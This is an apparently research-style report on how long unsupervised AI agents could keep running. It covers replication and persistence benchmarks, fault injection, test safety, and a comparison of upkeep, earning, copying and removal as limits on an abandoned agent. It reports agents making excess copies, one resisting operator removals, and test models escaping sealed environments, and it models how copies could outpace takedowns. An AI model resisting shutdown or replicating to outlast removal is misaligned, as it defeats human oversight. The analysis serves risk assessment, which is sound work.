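Zhang and colleagues also counted how often an agent made more copies than the task needed. Under rising load, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both made a copy in every trial, but only Qwen made too many, and it did so every time. When the automatic process was removing copies, Claude made too many in 90% of trials. These excess copies resemble the needless repairs discussed earlier, and a success rate alone would not show either.

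The researchers defend their simple scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, which leave out most of real driving to isolate a cause. They also mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies to a real user's cluster. But their agents had direct control of a cluster that somebody else set up and paid for, so none of them had to keep an account open or pay a bill.

### Levels of persistence

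*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tests persistence as well as replication and rates each on a scale from 0 to 5. At persistence level 0, a copy ends when the program that started it ends. At level 1 it keeps running in the background, and at level 2 a scheduler restarts it at set times. Higher levels mean deeper integration with the machine.

This scale measures how firmly a copy is installed, not how long it keeps working. If its model key expires, a level 2 copy will still restart on schedule but fail every time, like the Kubernetes container with the expired key.

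Eight models each attempted five short tasks inside containers and passed 26 of the 40 attempts. The highest level any model reached on either scale was 2, which is also the highest the tasks cover. The agents kept no memory between tasks. Raizada and colleagues left out buying computing power because it was too complex to simulate, though they consider it central to higher levels of persistence.

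The overall score also rewards speed and low use of resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five and came last. A score for upkeep would have to weigh these factors differently, because speed usually matters less for an agent that runs for months.

### What a short episode leaves out

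*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several measures of a run's length, including steps, tokens, clock time and sessions. The vending machine simulation described earlier ran for more than 20 million tokens, and RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, sets time limits of up to eight hours. Neither is long in calendar time, and most faults in an agent's surroundings arise as calendar time passes.

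The next table gives the chance that an eight-hour episode starting at a random moment would include each of four events. The event rates come from earlier sections, and the first is illustrative.

| Event | Assumed frequency | Chance in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | Once a week | About 1 in 21 |
| Expiry of a 90-day token | Every 90 days | 1 in 270 |
| Retirement of the model | Every 14 months | About 1 in 1,300 |
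| One Dockerfile ceasing to build | 0.17 a year | About 1 in 6,400 |

Even these chances are too high for most tests, because researchers normally build a fresh environment for each episode, with a new token, compatible packages and a model that is still in service. A new 90-day token cannot expire during the episode.

A fresh start also leaves no time for errors to build up in an agent's memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for such errors with program-generated histories of up to about 240 sessions, or eight months at one session a day. The program plants facts at known points, so researchers can trace a wrong answer to a fact that the agent lost, one that similar facts crowded out, or one that had gone out of date. However, the sessions contain no expiring logins or changing software.

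Quiet periods are missing too. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor something over time, notes that most long tests run in one uninterrupted loop with little or no waiting. Such tests don't measure whether an agent can leave a healthy system alone for a week.

Some problems appear only in longer runs. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran agents for 12 hours or more and recorded interruptions to the service supplying the model. GPT-5.4 had many more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after six hours. A four-hour test would have missed most of that difference.

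### What a clean record proves

Suppose a group of agents has run for a total of T agent-days without a failure. That doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. As in the survival formula, the chance of seeing no failures in T days at a constant rate of r per day is e^(−rT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

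e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

One hundred eight-hour runs without a failure add up to 33.3 agent-days. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3/33.3, or 0.09 failures a day, which is one every 11 days. At that rate, an agent would have almost no chance of lasting 26 weeks. The last column below shows this chance, assuming the true rate is at the limit.

| Record without a failure | Agent-days | Failure rate still possible | Chance of lasting 26 weeks |
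|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of 50 minutes | 3.5 | One every 28 hours | Practically nil |
| 100 runs of 8 hours | 33 | One every 11 days | Practically nil |
| 10 runs of 30 days | 300 | One every 100 days | 16% |
| 10 runs of 26 weeks | 1,820 | One every 20 months | 74% |
| 29 runs of 26 weeks | 5,278 | One every 4.8 years | 90% |

If an agent runs for a total time T without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/T. One failure raises that limit to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to 6.3/T. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 90% chance of lasting 26 weeks takes 29 full-length runs if none fails, or 46 if one does.

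The same reasoning applies to trials as to days. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies in ten trials under rising load, but an agent that did so in 26% of trials would still have a 5% chance of getting through ten without doing it.

If the failure rate were constant, about 15,800 faultless eight-hour runs would match the last row, since they also add up to more than 14 years of running. But an agent whose token expires after 90 days would pass every one of those runs and still stop on day 90 of continuous operation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk of failure rose as agents took more steps in a task. If the same happens over months, adding up short runs makes an agent look safer than it is. Full-length runs don't depend on a constant failure rate, because they directly test whether an agent survives 26 weeks.

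### Running agents for months

The most realistic test is to leave agents running for months. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that a research agent worked for ten days, eight of them on its own schedule without prompting, and ran about 40 experiments. Even if nothing had gone wrong in those eight days, the failure rate could still be as high as one every 2.7 days under the 3/T limit.

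The cost of a proper test depends mainly on how busy the agents are. At the AI Village's rate of nearly $8 per agent-hour, running 29 agents for 26 weeks would cost about $1 million. Model usage for 29 copies of the shop's agent, with an empty mailbox and fresh sessions on GPT-6.2 Sol, would cost between $1,000 and $2,500.

Testing an agent for months is harder because models are replaced so often. If a model is in use for 14 months, a six-month test takes up nearly half that time, and the model's successor may behave differently. Researchers would also have to avoid repairing the agent during the test. If someone does repair it, they could record that as the end of the agent's unattended run, then continue the test to see what fails next.

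### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see how a system responds. Researchers don't have to wait for faults to happen, and they know what they broke and when.

One method is to alter the results that an agent's tools return. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) first runs an agent normally and records every response. It then runs the agent again with one response altered, replaying the recorded responses wherever the agent makes the same calls, so a developer can test a fix against the same fault. Across 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%, but that agent still handled out-of-date data correctly only 30% to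 40% of the time.

The experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) make the same distinction between faults that produce an error message, such as a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, and corrupted results that look normal. An injected fault has no effect if the agent never calls the faulty tool. The researchers aimed two of their fault types at tools that the correct solution uses, but those faults still took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials.

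A test also has to distinguish an honest failure from an invented answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a real file system, database and local web server, with nine types of fault and 30 tasks whose correct answers are known. Each task has another route to the answer, so an agent can recover by looking for it. Adding a second model that checked claims against the tools' output increased correct recoveries and reduced fabrication.

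The number of faults matters as much as their realism. Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested fault probabilities from 0 to 50% at each eligible tool step. At 10%, a task with ten such steps has a 65% chance of including at least one fault. They also gave every method the same random seeds, so that luck would not decide the result.

Fault injection measures repair coverage. An agent that meets one fault a week needs 99.6% coverage to have a 90% chance of lasting 26 weeks. By the 3/T reasoning, demonstrating that coverage takes about 750 injected faults without a failed repair, roughly the number that 29 agents would meet in 26 weeks. At an hour per fault, 25 agents working in parallel could finish the test in 30 hours instead of half a year. A perfect score on Mazumder and Lia's 120 scenarios would show only that coverage was at least 97.5%, which at one fault a week means a mean survival of at least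 40 weeks.

These figures are valid only if the injected faults resemble the real ones in kind and frequency. Nobody has published reliable data on how often each kind of fault affects a long-running agent, and researchers can inject only faults they have thought of. An agent might pass 750 tests on timeouts and renamed fields and then stop working because of a rule change like npm's.

Results also age quickly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) injected faults into agents running mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google retired within months of the paper.

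### Replaying a year on a simulated clock

A simulated clock can let a test cover a long period of operation without the wait. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, gives the agent's programs a false date and time. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent is working and jumps to the next scheduled event when nothing is happening, so a month-long scenario takes hours. Timers inside unmodified programs such as Claude Code and Hermes follow the false clock, so their own scheduled jobs and memory routines run on the right simulated day.

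To check whether the jumps distorted results, the researchers ran 50 scenarios from an existing benchmark, Gaia2, on both the original system and their own. Every scheduled event arrived on time, and results differed between the two systems about as often as between two runs of the same system. The researchers also compared ten models over 30 simulated workdays of office-style tasks. The best combination of model, harness and memory passed 81.8% of the graded rounds.

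This appears to be the closest existing test to months of operation, but its events are tasks, changes to the working environment, session starts and stops, scheduled jobs and memory routines, not expiring credentials or a year of package releases. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a related design, WaitBench, that combines a simulated clock with injected faults and a simulated person who approves requests after a delay. It is meant to compare harnesses by what waiting costs, whether each wake-up arrives exactly once, and what happens to a task when the process responsible for it dies.

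No published test appears to replay a full year of changes to an agent's surroundings. For the shop's agent, one could work like this:

1. The researchers build the agent stack as it would have stood on the starting date, using archived versions of every package.
2. They replace the package registry, mailbox and courier with stand-ins on a closed network. They have to do this because real servers would reject a machine whose clock was months out, or seem to have invalid certificates.
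3. As the simulated date advances, the stand-ins publish each package release on its historical date, change their interfaces according to real change logs, and let tokens and certificates expire.
4. A relay passes the agent's model calls to a real model, and refuses the old model's name after its retirement date.
5. A hidden program sends test orders throughout. It records the first day on which customers get wrong answers or none, and every change the agent makes to a part that was working.

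The simulated clock would skip the waiting between turns, but the agent would still have to run every turn. At 48 heartbeats a day, a simulated year has 17,520 heartbeats. If each took 30 seconds, simulating the year would take about six days. With 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per heartbeat, the year's idle turns would cost $70 to $175 at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price. Twenty-nine simulated half-years run in parallel could finish in about three days.

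The replay would still miss some faults, such as memory leaks and disk wear, because they don't build up during hours that the clock skips. A model trained after the replayed year may already know which packages broke and how to fix them, and would then do better on the replay than against new changes. Mixing in invented changes would reduce this advantage, but somebody would have to write them and check that they resemble real ones.

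### Keeping the tests safe

Realistic tests give agents internet access, accounts and money, and agents can do real harm with them. In July 2026, Anthropic said a review of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs had found three incidents in which a model reached the internet from an environment meant to be sealed and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). A misconfiguration had left the environment open. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, and in ten of them the agents acted outside the scope of the test. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that AISI is adding stricter network controls and monitoring to catch such actions sooner.

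Those rates don't transfer directly to upkeep tests, because the challenges involved hacking and AISI had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity filters. An upkeep test can give the agent an ordinary job, such as answering order mail, with a spending cap and no reason to touch anyone else's systems. It doesn't need to involve copying. A replay on a closed network is safer still, provided the researchers check that the network is closed. A live run lasting months needs continuous monitoring by people who don't repair the agent.

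In the test where Zhang and colleagues had copies removed, an agent succeeded by keeping its service going despite the removals. An upkeep test, however, should treat a deliberate stop by the operator as the proper end of a run. Otherwise it would reward agents for resisting the people in charge of them, and training on that score could strengthen this behaviour.

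## Is upkeep the main limit on unsupervised agents?

The shopkeeper owns the shop's agent, pays its bills and can switch it off. If the shopkeeper moved abroad and forgot about it, the agent would become unsupervised, meaning it would have no operator. The faults described in earlier sections are only one of several things that could then end its run.

### Stating the claim

A running agent with no operator stops when a fault it can't repair disables it, when its money runs out, or when somebody removes it. An agent doesn't need to copy itself to keep running, but one that can copy itself may leave a replacement behind.

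The claim is that an unsupervised agent would fail at upkeep before it failed at copying itself, earning money or avoiding removal. This would mean that an unrepaired fault is more likely to end the agent than an empty account or removal, and that copying doesn't make up for such faults. The claim is only about which failure would come first, and people who remove an agent that nobody controls may well be right to do so.

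### What researchers have said

Few researchers have addressed this question directly, and no published work appears to rank the four limits. The closest discussion is *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which considers agents that could pay for and extend their own operation. It calls reliability over long runs a "central technical bottleneck", meaning that small mistakes accumulate during paid work. It also lists weak evidence that agents can earn enough to support themselves, a lack of tests that count costs as well as revenue, and the difficulty of an agent changing its own code without breaking it. Two of these four problems concern earning and two are close to upkeep, and the paper doesn't rank them.

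The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, judged long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible" because agents lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. It treats the ability to keep running despite shutdown attempts as a separate gap. The judgement predates the models that METR now credits with being able to complete week-long tasks.

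*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, identifies self-copying as the ability AI systems lack, based on a 2025 assessment by AISI. In Palisade Research's May 2026 tests, agents did copy themselves, but only onto weakly defended machines.

A broader question is whether AI systems could survive without people. Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in January 2026 that they would have to "continuously battle entropy" by maintaining power stations, buildings and chips. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, while the writer Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gave the cost and difficulty of repair as a main obstacle. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor can't replace a worker. Cotra thought the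 robots' "brains" were the bigger problem.

For now, a software agent leaves all that physical work to people. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems depend on an electricity grid run by human operators. The claim examined here is therefore about upkeep of the agent's own stack, assuming that people maintain the physical infrastructure.

### The case for upkeep

Upkeep is the only constant demand of the four. An agent with savings can go for months without earning, may never need to copy itself, and may never attract attention if it bothers nobody. But it has to deal with every serious fault soon after it occurs.

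Faults come from every part of an agent's stack, and their rates add up. If each of the five parts had one fatal fault a year on average, the agent would last about ten weeks. If the model never failed, the agent would still last only 13 weeks.

Some repairs also need a legal person. Qu and colleagues note that agents have no personal identity, which they would need to use ordinary banks. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) met the same barrier in *OpenLife*, where they set up six agents, each meant to keep itself going rather than do an assigned job. They write that an agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet by itself, so people created the accounts.

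This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the same barrier also prevents earning. An agent without a bank account can neither renew its card nor receive a payment. Whether an expired card is a failure of upkeep or of earning is partly a matter of definition. Here it counts as a failure of upkeep if the agent has the money and only the renewal is missing.

The deployment evidence is no more decisive. People repaired most of the long-running agents described earlier, but they also paid for all of them.

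People did much of the upkeep in OpenLife, so it shows what limits agents next. Each agent had a fixed monthly budget, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when its budget ran out. Early on, a timer woke one of the agents every five minutes, and that agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, so Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval. Over about twelve weeks, the agents found many ways of earning closed to them and had increasing trouble logging in, though the group recorded its first outside income.

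Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that five of six agents in a Japanese project later stopped running and one, called Sami, survived. The name and the number of agents match OpenLife, but the source is a company newsletter, and it describes a single grant of $600 per agent, which doesn't fit the monthly budget in the OpenLife paper. If the report is right and the five ran out of money, they stopped because they earned too little, while people were still doing the repairs.

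### Abandoned programs that last for years

Some programs have run for years after their makers stopped maintaining them. Conficker is a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and security companies first detected it in November 2008. Defenders soon took over the internet addresses through which its operators sent commands, and the operators abandoned it. The infected computers kept contacting those addresses, and the defenders logged each attempt.

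*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed these logs for 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a steady percentage, with a median of 37% a year. The decline was 23% a year in countries with slow clean-up and over 50% in the fastest. In 2015 DomainTools, an internet security company, still saw more than 700,000 infected addresses.

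The median decline is 0.9% a week, or a mean survival of 111 weeks, which Conficker achieved without repairs. An agent with one fault a week would need to repair 99.1% of its faults to last as long.

PlugX, a spying program, has a similar history, and one version built in July 2020 spreads through USB drives. In September 2023 two researchers at the security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address that its operators had stopped using. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day were still contacting it. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* confirms that the operators no longer had control.

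All these figures count internet addresses rather than computers. Some providers give a customer a new address every day, and many machines in an office may share one address. Over six months the PlugX researchers saw 2.5 million different addresses, about 25 times the daily number. Asghari and colleagues reduced the error by counting addresses per hour, so their rates of decline are more reliable than any total. But both worms could still spread, and new infections probably replaced some of the lost ones. If so, a single infection lasted less than 111 weeks on average.

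The worms show that unmaintained software can last, but they are a weak guide to agents, for two reasons. First, they depended on very little. Conficker needed a Windows computer with power and a network connection, all of which the computer's owner supplied and repaired. It had no login to renew, no bill and no model. Many of its hosts also changed very little, since people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off updates. An agent that rents its model faces a model retirement about every 14 months. If agents couldn't switch models, retirements alone would stop them at almost twice the rate at which Conficker infections disappeared.

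The second reason is that an infection counted as alive if it merely called in. An agent that has lost its model but still has a running timer would pass that test, even though it could no longer serve the shop's customers.

An agent that runs on open weights doesn't need a rented model, but it does need powerful hardware. Most owners of computers infected with the Conficker worm didn't know, because it used so little of the machine. A large model keeps one or more expensive GPUs busy, and whoever pays for them is likely to notice. The comparison with worms would be more apt if a model that could maintain its own software ran easily on an ordinary office computer.

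### Replacing copies instead of repairing them

A population can survive even if no member ever repairs anything, as long as new copies appear faster than old ones stop. Qu and colleagues state a version of this condition in which copies are lost to takedowns:

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

The right-hand side should also include faults. If each copy stops at a total rate d and produces working copies at a higher rate b, a single copy's line of descendants dies out with probability d/b. With one fault a week and a repair coverage of 90%, d is 0.1 a week. An agent that made one copy every five weeks would then have an even chance of starting a line that lasts, and at least one of ten such agents would almost certainly do so.

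On this view, upkeep only has to keep a copy running until it is replaced. But copying doesn't fix outdated settings that every copy shares, so someone or something still has to keep the master version up to date. Qu and colleagues call this ability adaptation and place it at the last of their four levels, after earning and copying. An agent at the third level could make many copies of itself and still lose them all the next time a service it used changed.

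Copies also cost money. If $600 pays for 29 weeks of one agent, it pays for less than three weeks of ten agents. Until each copy earns at least what it costs, copying makes the money run out sooner. A worm avoids this problem by running on machines that other people pay for, which gives those people a reason to remove it.

### Paying people to do the upkeep

An agent with money could hire people for the repairs it can't do, which would make upkeep a running cost rather than a separate limit. That cost may be modest. If the agent has one fault a week and fixes 95.5% of them itself, the earlier estimate for a good repairer, it would need help about 2.3 times a year. Assuming each visit costs $100, that is about $4.50 a week, compared with the roughly $21 a week its operator pays to run ColonistOne.

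Andon Labs' agents already direct paid workers, though the company employs those workers. Cotra and Lee discuss this on a much larger scale, with an AI system using cameras and earpieces to instruct people. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers, though he hopes nobody would accept such an arrangement.

An agent that can afford to hire a technician still can't call one after a fault has disabled it, so it would have to arrange a maintenance contract in advance and rely on someone else to notice that it has stopped working. And if the hired person holds the agent's bank account, that person can close it, so the agent would again have a supervisor.

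How much agents can earn is uncertain. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which the agents they mention succeeded about 2.5% of the time. An agent described earlier took 41 days to earn its first $6.74, and at that pace a year's income wouldn't pay for a single visit.

### Removal before decay

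Outsiders can shut down a program long before it would stop on its own. French authorities and Sekoia led an international operation against PlugX that used the worm's own deletion command. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, courts issued nine warrants from August 2024, and by early January 2025 the operation had removed the program from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that a clean-up in ten countries reached 5,539 addresses.

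Together, the two figures cover at most about a tenth of the addresses that had been calling in each day, and the clean-up came four years after the worm was created. Efforts against Conficker were even slower. Several countries set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. They suggest that internet providers may have seen little urgency in cleaning up a worm that could no longer receive orders.

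An agent on a commercial model is far easier to stop than a worm that has spread to a million homes, since the provider can close one account. Whether anyone does so depends mostly on what the agent is doing, because people have a reason to look for an abandoned agent that harms someone but not for one that answers a shop's mail.

### Comparing the limits

The next table gives a favourable, a middle and an unfavourable value for each limit, from the agent's point of view. Every column assumes one fault a week, a starting sum of $600 and no income. The middle column uses the costs operators reported paying for ColonistOne, and the last column uses those reported for an AI Village agent, scaled up to continuous running.

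| Limit | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep: repair coverage | 99% (assumed) | 95.5% (partly measured) | 89.1%, restarts only (assumed) |
| Earning: weekly cost, and how long $600 lasts | $3.36, 179 weeks (assumed) | $21, 29 weeks (measured) | $1,340, 3 days (measured) |
| Removal: rate per week | 0.5% (measured, Conficker) | 0.9% (measured, Conficker) | 25% (assumed) |
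| Copying: time to make one copy | 50 minutes (measured, weakly defended machines) | 10 weeks (assumed) | Never (assumed) |

The Conficker rates are only a stand-in for removal. They include computers that their owners replaced, and no one has measured how quickly people find and stop unsupervised agents.

For a single agent, fatal faults and removals arrive at a combined rate a = λ(1 − c) + r, where r is the removal rate. The money runs out at a fixed time T, so the survival formula with a deadline gives a mean survival of (1 − e^(−aT))/a. The money runs out first with probability e^(−aT), and the remaining probability is split between fatal faults and removal in proportion to their rates. Each row below changes one value and keeps the others at their middle values.

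| Case | Mean survival | Fault comes first | Money runs out first | Removal comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All middle values | 15 weeks | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Coverage 99% | 22 weeks | 22% | 58% | 20% |
| Coverage 89.1% | 8 weeks | 89% | 3% | 7% |
| Cost $3.36 a week | 19 weeks | 83% | Almost 0 | 17% |
| Cost $1,340 a week | 3 days | 2% | 98% | Under 1% |
| Removal 0.5% a week | 15 weeks | 69% | 24% | 8% |
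| Removal 25% a week | 3 weeks | 15% | Almost 0 | 85% |

With middle values, upkeep is the most likely to fail first, as claimed. Running cost can change that result most, because its highest value is 400 times its lowest, while the ratio is 50 for removal and 11 for faults that get past repair. A cheap agent will probably have a fatal fault long before it runs out of money. A busy agent with no income will go bankrupt within days, so its repair skills will hardly matter. An agent that people are actively looking for will probably be removed before either happens.

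Copying doesn't change this ranking while the agent earns nothing, because all the copies draw on the same $600. If each copy covered its own costs, the population could grow at the middle values, since one new copy every ten weeks outpaces a combined loss of 5.4% a week. The main upkeep risk would then be faults that hit every copy at once.

The fault rate is the weakest number in the comparison because it hasn't been measured for settled agents. In the middle case, an agent is more likely to break down than to run out of money first, but the reverse would be true if faults came less often than about once every two weeks. At the three faults a day that Bottleneck Labs' agent met on its new machine, breakdown would be far more likely to come first. A few months of fault logs from ordinary agents, including the faults that restarts cleared, would narrow the estimate. The result also depends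 on coverage, the share of faults an agent repairs itself. With the other middle values unchanged, an agent that repaired about 98% of its faults would be as likely to run out of money as to break down, and at higher coverage it would be more likely to run out of money.
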